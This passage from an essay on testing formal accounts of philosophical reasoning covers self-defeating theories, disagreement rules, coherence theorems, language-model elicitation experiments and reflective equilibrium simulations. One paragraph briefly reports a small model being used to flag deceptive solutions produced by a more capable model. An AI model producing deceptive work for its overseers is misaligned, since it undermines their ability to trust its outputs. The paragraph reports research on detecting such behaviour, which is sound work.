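Zalta had blocked the paradox with a rule of grammar that didn't allow a property's name to be formed from a formula about encoding. K therefore had no name in the system.

Daniel Kirchner encoded the system in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people build proofs and checks every step. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) explain how the paradox came back in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*. Kirchner first built a mathematical model in which Zalta's axioms were true. He then added a layer that allowed only Zalta's own axioms and rules, so that statements that were true only because of how the model was built wouldn't count as theorems of the system. A routine rule caused trouble because it couldn't be verified for some names that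 contained a description of the form "the thing such that...". The rule allows a move from "x has the property of being so-and-so" to "x is so-and-so" and back.

When the researchers assumed that the rule held for those names too, they derived a contradiction in Isabelle. A loophole in the grammar allowed formulas about encoding inside descriptions. They could therefore use a contrived description to name a property that belongs to exactly the things that K would belong to, and the old paradox followed.

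Zalta, one of the three researchers, changed the theory so that it now allows names like K's but treats the paradoxical ones as referring to nothing. Kirchner and colleagues report that no important theorem was lost. People found this paradox by working out why Isabelle had rejected a step that everyone had taken for granted, whereas Leo-II had found Gödel's unprompted.

### How much a clean result is worth

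A prover's failure to find a contradiction is weak evidence that there isn't one. Benzmüller turned the steps of Gödel's and Scott's arguments into 294 theorems, all known to be provable, and gave them to six automated provers. Together, they proved 232 within a minute per theorem. One of them, Zipperposition, proved 101 in a single mode and 213 with the mix of strategies its developers recommend. A badly configured prover could miss a contradiction just as easily as it missed those theorems, so a tester should have a model of an account before calling it consistent.

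The result also applies only to the encoding, which may not be faithful to the account. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) judge an encoding partly by whether it makes the original argument valid. This is a charitable way to read a philosopher, but a tester who used the same criterion would be choosing the encoding partly because it lets the account pass.

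Consistency is easy to achieve. An account whose only rule is "never change your mind" has no contradictions. It makes a good baseline, because if this account passes a test, passing the same test is only weak evidence that another account is good.

### Theories that fail by their own standard

The verification principle is the best-known example of a principle that fails when applied to itself. The logical empiricists, philosophers who were most influential between the world wars, held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or if experience could verify it. They used this to dismiss much of traditional metaphysics as meaningless. But the principle is neither true by definition nor verifiable by experience, so it is meaningless by its own standard.

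Its defenders could reply that they were stipulating what "meaningful" would mean. Williamson (2025) points out in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* that this would have made their accusation harmless, because a metaphysician needn't mind being "meaningless" in a sense that someone has just stipulated.

Williamson sets out some very modest demands for consistency between a philosopher's theories and practice. Their methods should be good by the standard of their theory of knowledge, their writing should be meaningful by the standard of their theory of language, and they should exist according to their metaphysics. Peter Unger failed to meet the last demand when he once argued for the conclusion "I do not exist".

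Williamson thinks that when a theory defeats itself, this is usually a symptom of a wider fault. The logical empiricists, for example, held the broader theory that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it. Someone could verify "Jo is at home" by phoning, ringing the doorbell or looking through the window, and nothing in English picks out one of these as the method that gives the sentence its meaning. So the theory failed for ordinary sentences as well as when applied to itself.

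He finds the same pattern in the view that a statement's meaning is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If the truths of philosophy are necessary, they are true in every possible world, so on this view they all mean the same as "0 = 0", and philosophy (including the view itself) looks trivial. But the problem isn't specific to philosophy. Someone who is bad at multiplication can believe that a square floor with 17 rows of 17 tiles has 17² tiles without believing that it has 289, even though the two statements are true in the same worlds.

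When an account fails when applied to itself, the next step is to look for the same failure in ordinary cases. If the same failure occurs there, the account has a serious fault. If it doesn't, the designer might reasonably make an exception for the account itself, as Adam Elga did for rules about disagreement.

### Rules about disagreement

Suppose Ann is 80% confident that people have free will, and Ben, who is just as clever and well informed, is 20% confident. According to conciliatory views, each should move towards the other's confidence. On a simple version, they should split the difference, so both end up at 50%.

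But philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Suppose Ben thinks that people should stick to their own view, and Ann trusts his judgement on this as much as her own. Her rule then requires her to move towards Ben's policy, under which she should stay at 80%, even though the same rule directly recommends 50%. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that views requiring people to conciliate about everything give incoherent advice.

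Elga's solution is to conciliate about many things, but not about disagreement itself. This sounds like special pleading, so he offers a comparison. *Consumer Reports* ranks itself the best consumer magazine year after year, and a reader complains that it makes an exception to its standards whenever it rates magazines. But if it ranked a rival first, and the rival recommended a different toaster, its readers couldn't follow all of its advice. He thinks a basic rule for forming beliefs must likewise endorse itself over its rivals.

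Not everyone accepts that the original rule was incoherent. Ann could split the difference about free will and suspend judgement on whether splitting the difference is right, much as people can follow a rule of grammar without an opinion on whether it's correct. A rule might also be correct even though most experts currently reject it and nobody could therefore reasonably believe it. Gausselin, in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, raises a similar problem that he thinks most standard replies can't solve. The debate seems unsettled, as the titles *No Hope for Conciliationism* and *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) suggest.

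An account of philosophical reasoning will almost certainly need some rule about disagreement, so its designer will have to face this problem. Elga's exemption solves it, but an account that exempts itself from its own scrutiny passes the self-application test automatically, and someone using it may never discover that it is wrong. Dai made the same complaint about Solomonoff induction. A designer who uses the exemption should at least show that the account can still be corrected by evidence of its own mistakes.

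### Immodest methods

The philosopher David Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, made the idea of self-endorsement exact. A method of forecasting can be used to estimate how accurate various methods will be, including itself. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. In symbols, M is immodest if

E_M[A(M)] ≥ E_M[A(N)] for every rival N,

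where A(N) is the accuracy of method N and E_M is the estimate that M gives. Lewis thought it would be unreasonable to adopt a method that isn't immodest, since anyone who trusted it would have to trust something else more.

He tried this on a family of methods that Carnap had described. Suppose someone has made n observations, s of them had a certain feature, and there are k possible features. The probability that the next one has the feature is

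(s + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The method learns more slowly when the number λ is larger. If three balls drawn from an urn of red and black balls are all red, the probability that the next ball is red is 1 with λ = 0, 0.8 with λ = 2, and about 0.51 with λ = 100.

Lewis found that, under certain assumptions, exactly one of these methods is immodest. This seemed to offer a way to choose λ without outside evidence. But the immodest method is sometimes λ = 0, which is unreasonable because it treats a fourth red ball as certain after three red ones. Lewis concluded that some assumption had to change, perhaps the measure of accuracy. A critic soon argued that the estimates should ignore possibilities that the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, all of Carnap's methods are immodest, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

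A simpler example shows how easily this happens. The Brier score is a standard penalty for forecasts: the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with credence p (its degree of belief that the event will happen) expects a forecast of q to incur a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

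The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when q equals p. So every agent expects to do best by reporting its own credence.

| | Expected penalty for reporting 0.2 | For reporting 0.7 | For reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with credence 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Agent with credence 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Both agents pass Lewis's test, and each expects the other to do worse. If events of this kind happen 20% of the time, the second agent's average penalty will be 0.41 instead of the 0.21 it expected, but only a record of actual outcomes would show this.

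The result also depends on the penalty. If the penalty is the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the agent with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so the agent would recommend a rival that is always certain. A designer who chooses the measure of accuracy can therefore decide whether an account endorses itself.

To run this test, a tester could give a formal account several accounts, including itself, with the main arguments for and against each, and see which it selects. The tester should then give the same input to each of the other accounts. If every account selects itself, the test doesn't show which is best. If an account consistently selects a particular rival, it has a real problem, and the rival is worth examining.

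### Why coherence need not indicate truth

Both checks test whether the account fits together. Two results in probability theory from the 2000s showed that a system that fits together better isn't always more likely to be true. Agreement can still raise our confidence, as when two strangers independently describe the same bank robber and we believe them more than we would believe either alone.

Erik Olsson's result, in *Against Coherence* (2005), concerns two witnesses who report the same thing. It assumes the following:

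- Each witness is either fully reliable or a guesser. A guesser makes the report with a probability equal to how likely the claim was beforehand.
- The two witnesses are equally likely to be reliable, and that chance is greater than zero.
- Neither influences the other.
- A measure of coherence depends only on how probable the claims are, and it doesn't give every case of agreement the same score.

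Olsson showed that no such measure is truth-conducive. A measure is truth-conducive if higher coherence always makes truth more probable, other things being equal. Suppose one claim was 10% likely beforehand and another was 40% likely. If each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable, two matching reports raise the first claim to 33% and the second to 52%. If the chance is 50%, they raise the first to 93% and the second to 89%, which reverses the order. Two witnesses who were guessing would rarely both pick an unlikely claim, so agreement on one is strong evidence, but only if there was a decent chance that the witnesses were reliable. A measure of coherence can't take that chance into account, because it doesn't depend on the witnesses.

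Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's result, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), covers any number of sources that report different claims. The sources are independent and equally reliable, and each is more likely to report its claim if the claim is true. Let x be the probability of a report if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. For three claims, the probability that all are true, given all three reports, is

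a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³),

where aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of them are false. Here are two invented sets of claims that were equally likely to be entirely true:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true beforehand (a₀) | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false (a₁) | 30% | 0% |
| Exactly two false (a₂) | 0% | 90% |
| All three false (a₃) | 60% | 0% |
| All true, after reports from good sources (x = 0.2) | 61% | 74% |
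| All true, after reports from poor sources (x = 0.8) | 15.5% | 14.8% |

Set B is more likely to be true when the sources are more reliable, and set A when they are less reliable. Whether a measure ranks one set as more coherent or ranks them equal, it's wrong for at least one kind of source. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that no ranking of all sets of claims by coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when the sources' reliability and the prior probability of the whole set are held fixed.

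If x = 1, the sources are as likely to report falsehoods as truths, and their agreement leaves the probability at its starting value, a₀. The theorems also assume that the sources are independent, but philosophers who have read the same books and had the same teachers are not independent.

Bovens and Hartmann themselves pointed out that many pairs of sets don't cross over like this, because one set comes out ahead at every level of reliability. Coherence can therefore still rank some sets, even if it can't rank them all. Olsson and Stefan Schubert later found that, on some measures, greater coherence makes it more likely that the witnesses are reliable, even though it doesn't always make their claims more likely to be true. Michael Huemer replied that people who value coherence can reject the independence assumptions behind the theorems.

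These replies preserve a modest role for coherence, but they give little support to a highly coherent philosophical system that rests on intuitions whose reliability nobody has checked.

### An experiment with mutually consistent labels

Some recent experiments on language models come close to a direct test of coherence as a guide to truth, because they apply it to questions that do have an answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took models that had only learned to predict text, and had them label statements as true or false without any correct labels to learn from. Their algorithm searched for a set of labels D with a high score on

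U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is high if the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Models trained on the labels were surprisingly close in accuracy to models trained on the correct ones. They scored 90.9% compared with 92.0% on a test of common misconceptions, and 77.0% compared with 78.1% on school mathematics. An older method that relied mainly on simple logical consistency reached only 63% and 67% on the same tests, so most of the success seems to have come from mutual predictability.

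Then the researchers designed a task to make the method fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, and the model had to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because many labellings were coherent and the search had no reason to settle on the one based on the sun. Coherence helped where the model already understood the relevant concept well. The theorems would lead one to expect this, since under them agreement adds no support unless the sources already have some credibility. Preliminary experiments in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) used a very small model to check solutions written by OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5. Scoring the solutions by how well they cohered with one another identified deceptive ones better than asking the small model to judge them directly.

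Later work makes the original successes look less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that showing a model a few examples with random labels achieved 53–93% of the improvement from showing it many correctly labeled ones. They also had trouble reproducing the algorithm's results. On one dataset, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%.

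They also found that the misconceptions test gave away answers. The consistency rule required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked false. The rule let the model infer that the four answers were all true or all false. They can't all be true, so they had to be false. Anyone who writes consistency rules for a formal account could give away answers in the same way.

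Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a related algorithm that needs less computation, along with other methods, on harder material. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Sorting statements into left and right is also coherent, and that distinction was apparently more prominent in the model. When the researchers mixed mathematics with claims about what governments ought to do, the methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. That is worrying for the use of coherence in philosophy, where many questions are more like the political ones.

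*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies Wen and colleagues' algorithm to everyday moral judgements. The algorithm was at least 81% accurate with all four models tested, but accuracy was measured against crowdworkers' judgements. The result is good evidence that the models had absorbed common moral opinion, but it doesn't show whether that opinion is right.

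Incoherence is easier to interpret. Suppose someone thinks that rain is 50% likely, and that a match is 90% likely to be cancelled if it rains and 20% likely if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, they should think that a cancellation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% likely. If they say 80%, at least one of their four numbers has to change, and we can see this without knowing anything about the weather. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading language models in this way. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times better than the least coherent, and persistent incoherence was a sign that a model was also wrong about the facts. The length of a model's reasoning did not predict which answers would be coherent.

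## Running the account on large numbers of artificial cases

An account that is free of contradictions might still never reach a result when someone runs it, or might reach a different one each time. A tester can look for these faults by generating thousands of artificial problems and having a computer work through them, without needing to know the correct answers. The best example of an account tested this way is the RE model, which Beisbart and colleagues built to make the idea of reflective equilibrium precise. Several researchers have since simulated it on a large scale.

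### Commitments, theories and the sentence pool

The RE model represents a topic by a sentence pool, which is a fixed list of sentences and their negations. A fixed set of valid arguments connects the sentences, so some of them imply others. An agent in the model has two sets of sentences from the pool:

- The agent's commitments are the sentences that the agent currently accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can conflict less openly, as when one commitment implies that another is false.
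- The agent's theory is a set of principles for systematizing the commitments. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, but the theory has to be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences, s1 to s7. Their sentences are only symbols, so the meanings here are invented to make the example easier to follow.

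| | Invented meaning | If s1 is true | If s2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | An act is wrong if, and only if, it harms someone | true | false |
| s2 | Lying is always wrong | false | true |
| s3 | It's fine to break a promise if this harms nobody | true | open |
| s4 | It's fine to tell your grandmother that you love a jumper you dislike | true | false |
| s5 | It's wrong to tell a buyer that a car's faulty brakes work | true | true |
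| s6 | It's wrong to lie to a friend to keep a surprise party secret | false | true |
| s7 | It's wrong to lie to a dying patient about how long she has left | open | true |

The principle about harm leaves s7 open because it's unclear whether the lie would harm the patient.

### How the model scores an agent's position

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. All three use the function G(x) = 1 − x², where x is how much is wrong and 1 is the best score.

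Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. For each of the n sentences (not counting negations), the model compares what the agent accepts with what the theory implies. The penalty is 1 if they contradict each other, 1 if the agent has a view that the theory doesn't imply, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which the agent has no view. If D is the sum of the penalties,

A = G(D / n).

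Faithfulness measures how much of the starting position the agent has kept. The penalty is 1 for each starting commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed, and there is no penalty for adding new ones. If D₀ is the sum of these penalties,

F = G(D₀ / n).

Systematicity rewards theories that get a lot of content from few principles:

S = G((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content).

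An empty theory scores 0. The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F,

where the three weights add up to 1. A global optimum is a combination of commitments and theory that no other combination beats, given the starting commitments. It is a full equilibrium state if, in addition, the commitments match the theory's content exactly.

### How the agent revises

The agent improves its score by taking turns:

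1. It keeps its commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z, out of all consistent theories.
2. It keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z, out of all sets without an open contradiction.
3. It repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

If several options tie for the best score, the agent keeps its current option when it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. Beisbart and colleagues call the state in which the process stops a fixed point.

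They prove that the process always stops, because each change raises the score, so the agent can't return to a position it has left, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. But the fixed point where it stops isn't always a global optimum. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, compares the combinations to the squares of a chessboard. The agent can see only its own row or column at each step, so it may miss a better square that it could reach only by changing its theory and commitments together. With the seven sentences, the board has 1,163 theories on one side and 2,186 sets of commitments on the other, or more than 2.5 million squares.

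### The seven sentences worked through

Suppose the agent is the woman who lied to her grandmother about the jumper. She starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5, one of the four starting positions in the paper. Her belief that lying is always wrong (s2) conflicts with her belief that her lie was fine (s4). The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

She first looks for a theory. Her commitments haven't changed yet, so faithfulness is 1 for every candidate. Four of the candidates score as follows:

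| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.948 | 1 | 0.982 |
| s2 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.940 |
| s2 and s3 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| s3, s4 and s5 | 0.980 | 0.750 | 0.855 |

The principle about harm, s1, scores highest overall. It contradicts her judgement on s2, for a penalty of 1, and it implies answers about s1 and s6, on which she has no view, for a penalty of 0.3 each. The total is 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)² ≈ 0.948. The theory in the last row fits her judgements better, but it's little more than a list of them, and it scores much lower on systematicity.

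She then adjusts her commitments to the new theory. If she accepts everything it implies, account rises to 1, but she has to reverse one starting commitment, s2, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)² ≈ 0.980, and Z is 0.998. If she instead kept s2 and accepted the rest of the theory's content, Z would be only 0.993, because a misfit with the theory lowers Z 3.5 times as much as a departure from her starting position.

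Another round changes nothing, so the process stops. She now believes that acts are wrong only if they harm someone, that lying isn't always wrong, and that the lie about the surprise party is fine. She still has no view about the dying patient. Her final position is a global optimum, because her starting commitments were inconsistent and any way of resolving the conflict means giving up at least one of them. It is also a full equilibrium state.

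The result seems sensible, but she didn't reach it in the way people usually describe. When the same woman first appeared, she gave up her principle because she was surer about the jumper. The model can't represent this, because it treats all commitments as equally firm. Here she gives up s2 because her other judgements fit together under s1. Beisbart and colleagues say that degrees of firmness would be easy to add, and that they left them out to limit the number of adjustable settings. The omission would matter most if someone claimed that philosophers reason as the model does.

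A working program is a good answer to critics who suspected that reflective equilibrium was a collection of metaphors that nobody could spell out consistently. Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting positions, with the same seven sentences and weights. The process ended at a global optimum in 95% of cases, and 75% of those were full equilibrium states. When they instead varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%.

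### A test with 576,000 setups

A single small example can make a model look better than it is, so Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran the model on a much wider range of cases. They used sentence pools of 12, 14, 16 and 18 sentences, including negations, so even the largest topic had only nine sentences that an agent could accept or reject. For each pool size, they generated 50 random sets of arguments and 20 random sets of starting commitments, which gave 4,000 problems in total. They tried 36 combinations of weights on every problem.

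They also compared four variants of the model, which made 576,000 setups in all. Two variants used the original quadratic function, G(x) = 1 − x², and two used a linear one, G(x) = 1 − x. In each pair, one variant searched all theories or all commitments at each step, like the original, and the other searched locally, so it could change the position on only one sentence at a time. Local search is closer to how people revise their views and needs far less computation.

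In the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, they report how often the process found the best available position:

| Variant | Fixed points that were global optima | Global optima that the process could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, wide search (the original) | 75–76% | 49% |
| Linear, wide search | 73% | 33% |
| Quadratic, local search | 33–35% | 27% |
| Linear, local search | 45–54% | 14% |

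The ranges arise because several runs from the same setup can end at the same fixed point, and one can count either the runs or the distinct results.

The original did best on average, but it fell well short of the 95% in the seven-sentence example. The share of fixed points that were full equilibrium states dropped much more steeply, from about 71% in the earlier test with random starting positions to 9% for the same variant in the chapter *Full RE States*. Part of the reason is that many of the 36 combinations put little weight on account, and a full equilibrium state requires perfect account. Still, anyone who judged the model by its first example would have expected far too much.

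More worryingly, the share of the local variants' fixed points that were global optima fell as the pools grew, although these variants are meant to handle topics too large for a full search. One exception to the averages is that the linear local variant found global optima more reliably than any of the others when systematicity had more weight than account.

The chapter *Consistency* tests whether the model removes contradictions. The rules require a consistent theory but allow inconsistent commitments, so contradictions can remain. When the starting commitments were inconsistent, 50–55% of the global optima had consistent commitments. The model rarely introduced new contradictions. When the starting commitments were consistent, only 2–5% of the global optima had inconsistent commitments.

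Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the variants perform, because the model's behaviour depends so much on the weights, the size of the pool and other details. They recommend choosing a variant to suit the particular use. This is a fair reading of the results, though it doesn't give the account a clear pass or fail.

### Why two of the weights decide whether contradictions survive

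The figure of about half is misleading for the linear variants. They removed every contradiction when account had more weight than faithfulness, and none when it had less. Of the 36 combinations of weights, account had more weight in 16, faithfulness had more in 16, and the two were equal in four. Their 55% average therefore mostly reflects which weights the researchers chose.

*The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to the same study, proves why this happens. In a linear variant, each disagreement between the agent's commitments and its theory lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the agent believes.

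- If the agent reverses the commitment, the account penalty falls by 1, which raises Z by α_A/n.
- The faithfulness penalty rises by 1 at most, which lowers Z by no more than α_F/n.

If α_A is larger than α_F, the change is always worth making, for this disagreement and every later one, so the agent continues until its commitments exactly match its theory, which is consistent. If α_F is larger, giving up a starting commitment to improve fit is never worthwhile, so an agent that starts with a contradiction keeps it.

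The quadratic variants have no such sharp line, because the penalty for each departure grows with the number already made. The agent may therefore correct its first mistake but not its third. With seven sentences, giving up one starting commitment lowers faithfulness by 1/49, a second by a further 3/49, and a third by a further 5/49.

The weights still matter a great deal. If we swap the weights on account and faithfulness in the example of the jumper, the woman again adopts the theory that acts are wrong only if they harm someone. But now she also keeps her commitment that lying is always wrong, although her theory implies that it's false. Her position is again a global optimum, with the same score of 0.998.

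The simulation results don't show which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to choose them, including looking for the weights that give the most plausible results and best match what supporters of reflective equilibrium expect. If the weights are chosen this way, the model's agreement with those expectations is not evidence in its favour.

### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

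Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that it permits almost anything. If two people can follow the method perfectly and end up with opposite views, it's hard to see how following it could justify either view. Freivogel used the RE model to test three versions of this objection. He searched for weights that often lead to full equilibrium states and chose 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. He counted only fixed points that were full equilibrium states.

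He first tested whether the method gives a single result. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each set linking seven sentences, and two random starting positions for each set. Of the 26,000 starting positions, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium state, and 77% of those led to exactly one. The rest led to several, because the agent sometimes has to break a tie at random. In 2,444 pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium state, but the two states were the same in only 27% of those pairs.

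Next, he asked whether the method at least brings agents closer together. Two positions are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Some of this increase is automatic, because a position that contradicts itself isn't compatible with anything. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, while full equilibrium states never do. A second measure, the number of sentences the two agents agree on, rose only slightly.

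Finally, he tested whether the method permits every combination of views by running all 2,186 possible starting positions for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 of the starting positions led to a full equilibrium state, and they reached only 22 different states. So the method rules out most combinations of views.

The model doesn't rule out any single view. In all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in at least one full equilibrium state, and so did its negation. Freivogel replies that people who learn that others have reached very different equilibria should treat this as a reason to think again, which the agents in the model can't do. That may be good advice, but then something outside the model has to rule out bad views.

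Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found even less agreement. Their agents consider one case at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYNY. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how much another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. A principle with YYYY as its central case and a tolerance of one feature in four covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in a single feature.

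Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If the intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can do one of four things:

- change the central case
- change the tolerance
- suppress the intuition
- put the case off until later

The rules guarantee that every agent reaches an equilibrium. The researchers counted how many different equilibria a group of ten agents reached. When the agents started with different principles, the average was close to ten, so hardly any two of them agreed. When they started with the same principle, they reached fewer equilibria but still diverged, and they diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions. Each conflict between an intuition and a principle gives the agents another chance to respond differently, and these differences accumulate.

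The agents did well only when they shared the starting principle, the order of the cases, the number of intuitions, the habits for resolving conflicts and the ranking of features by importance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely ever to share so much.

Some of this divergence probably comes from a simplification in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model. Its agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so an early decision limits all the later ones. Agents in the RE model see every sentence from the start and can drop any commitment at any step. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the two models, because they represent different versions of the method. But the contrast shows that nobody can test whether reflective equilibrium converges without first saying which version they mean.

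Communication seems to help agents converge on one principle. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes a follow-up in which Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents told one another how they had classified each case. The better connected the agents were, the more likely they were to converge. But their judgements were no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the principle is right.

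### Does the method return what was put in?

The opposite complaint is that the method hardly changes anything. The philosopher Richard Brandt said that it seemed to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this by comparing the RE model with two baselines that he had deliberately made conservative:

- Streamlining finds the smallest set of sentences from which the starting commitments follow, and then adjusts the commitments to match exactly what that set implies.
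- Simplistic adaptation leaves the starting commitments alone if they are consistent. If they aren't, it gives up one of them at random.

He ran 11,250 setups, using 225 sets of arguments, 25 starting positions and two combinations of weights. He measured how far each procedure moved from the starting position, how often it left a contradiction in place, and how simple the resulting principles were.

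The result depended on the weights. With one combination, the model stayed closer to the starting position than streamlining did, left more contradictions in place than simplistic adaptation did, and produced principles about as simple as those from streamlining. With the other combination, it beat the baselines on all three measures. The combinations that worked well generally put a lot of weight on account and systematicity. With badly chosen weights, the model was worse at removing contradictions than a procedure that throws away a belief at random. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium isn't too conservative, but his results support only the narrower claim that it needn't be.

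The distance measure is harder to interpret than the other two. Moving far from the starting position is good only if the starting position was bad, and a procedure that replaced all the agent's views at random would score very well on this measure.

The example of the seven sentences shows how bad a view a conservative method can accept. Suppose someone starts with the single commitment that it isn't wrong to tell a buyer that a car's faulty brakes work (the negation of s5). Both of the principles in the example imply s5, so he has to reject them. His theory in the model becomes that lying about the brakes isn't wrong, and he adds the rejection of s1 and s2 to his commitments. The theory fits his commitments perfectly, it has only one principle, and he has kept everything he started with, so account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1. Z is therefore 1 too, whatever the weights. The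 woman with the jumper got only 0.998, because she had to change her mind about something.

The model doesn't represent the difference between a good starting commitment and a terrible one, so the problem would exist even in a bug-free program, and more simulations wouldn't reveal it. A tester who wants to know whether the results are right has to get that information from elsewhere.

### Choices that nobody has justified

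Simulations also help identify which of a designer's arbitrary decisions affect the results. Freivogel and Cacean remark in the *Introduction* to their study that the quadratic form of G has no stated motivation. With this form, a small misfit between theory and commitments hardly matters when the fit is otherwise good, but matters much more when the fit is already poor.

Another of the four starting positions in Beisbart and colleagues' paper shows the difference. The agent starts with commitments s3 to s7. Suppose it first adopts the theory consisting of s2 and s3, one of the two best at that step. Dropping s3 from the theory would raise the weighted score for systematicity by 0.011 but lower the weighted score for account by 0.030. The agent then adjusts its commitments, which improves the fit. Dropping s3 would now lower the account score by only 0.007 and still raise the systematicity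 score by 0.011, so the agent removes s3 from the theory. In the next step, it drops s3 from its commitments too.

The agent has lost its opinion about harmless broken promises because that opinion didn't follow from the principle the agent chose, although nothing in the example counted against it. The decision was also very close, with the final step improving the score by about 0.001. The agent would have kept its opinion if the weight on faithfulness had been 0.12 instead of 0.1 and the weight on systematicity had been lower by the same amount. With a linear G, the agent would have chosen a theory with a single principle straight away and ended in the same kind of position.

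The measure of systematicity is odd as well. A theory with one principle always scores 1, however little follows from it. "Lying about the brakes isn't wrong" therefore scores as high as a principle that settles six of the seven questions. Freivogel and Cacean acknowledge that the measure has shortcomings and discuss alternatives in an appendix.

Most philosophical topics are also far larger than the ones in the simulations. With nine sentences, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible sets of commitments, because the agent can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence. A realistic topic could easily need a hundred sentences, which gives about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets. No computer could search them all, so a tester would have to use local search and couldn't check whether a result was the best one available. The pool of sentences is also fixed from the start, so the agent can't come up with new principles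 or test cases, although doing so is a large part of what philosophers do.

The computer generated the arguments by linking sentences at random, with one or two premises each, and it picked most of the starting positions at random too. The percentages therefore describe an artificial population, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in ethics or the theory of knowledge. For example, about 45% of the starting positions in Freivogel and Cacean's study were inconsistent, but this is not evidence of how often real people's views are. Comparisons between variants are more trustworthy, since all the variants were tested on the same problems, but they can still be unreliable when they depend on few cases. Freivogel and Cacean warn that some of their results vary more from one set of arguments to another than their error bars indicate.

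One remedy is to design the arguments to resemble a real debate. Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe a study by Richard Lohse, who used a local variant of the RE model to investigate Rawls's hope that citizens with different moral doctrines could still agree on a conception of justice. Lohse set up arguments that connected several doctrines, a conception of justice and other moral and political claims, and ran separate agents from different starting positions. Agreement on the conception of justice was more likely when more of the doctrines implied that conception. Rawls had suspected this, so the result is unsurprising, but it's easier to interpret than a percentage from random arguments.

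Another remedy is to compare models that different people have built. The same overview includes a proposal by Finnur Dellsén, on which a person is in reflective equilibrium if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and everything they accept follows from the comprehensive theory that those degrees of belief support best. He doesn't say how a person would reach equilibrium, so nobody can yet run his account from a starting position as they can the RE model. But a tester could take the positions in which the RE model stops, supply suitable degrees of belief, and check how many of those positions also meet Dellsén's definition.

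## Replaying philosophical problems that were later settled

In a historical replay, the tester gives the account a problem as it stood before philosophers settled it, and compares the account's result with the answer they later accepted, which is treated as correct.

### How a replay works

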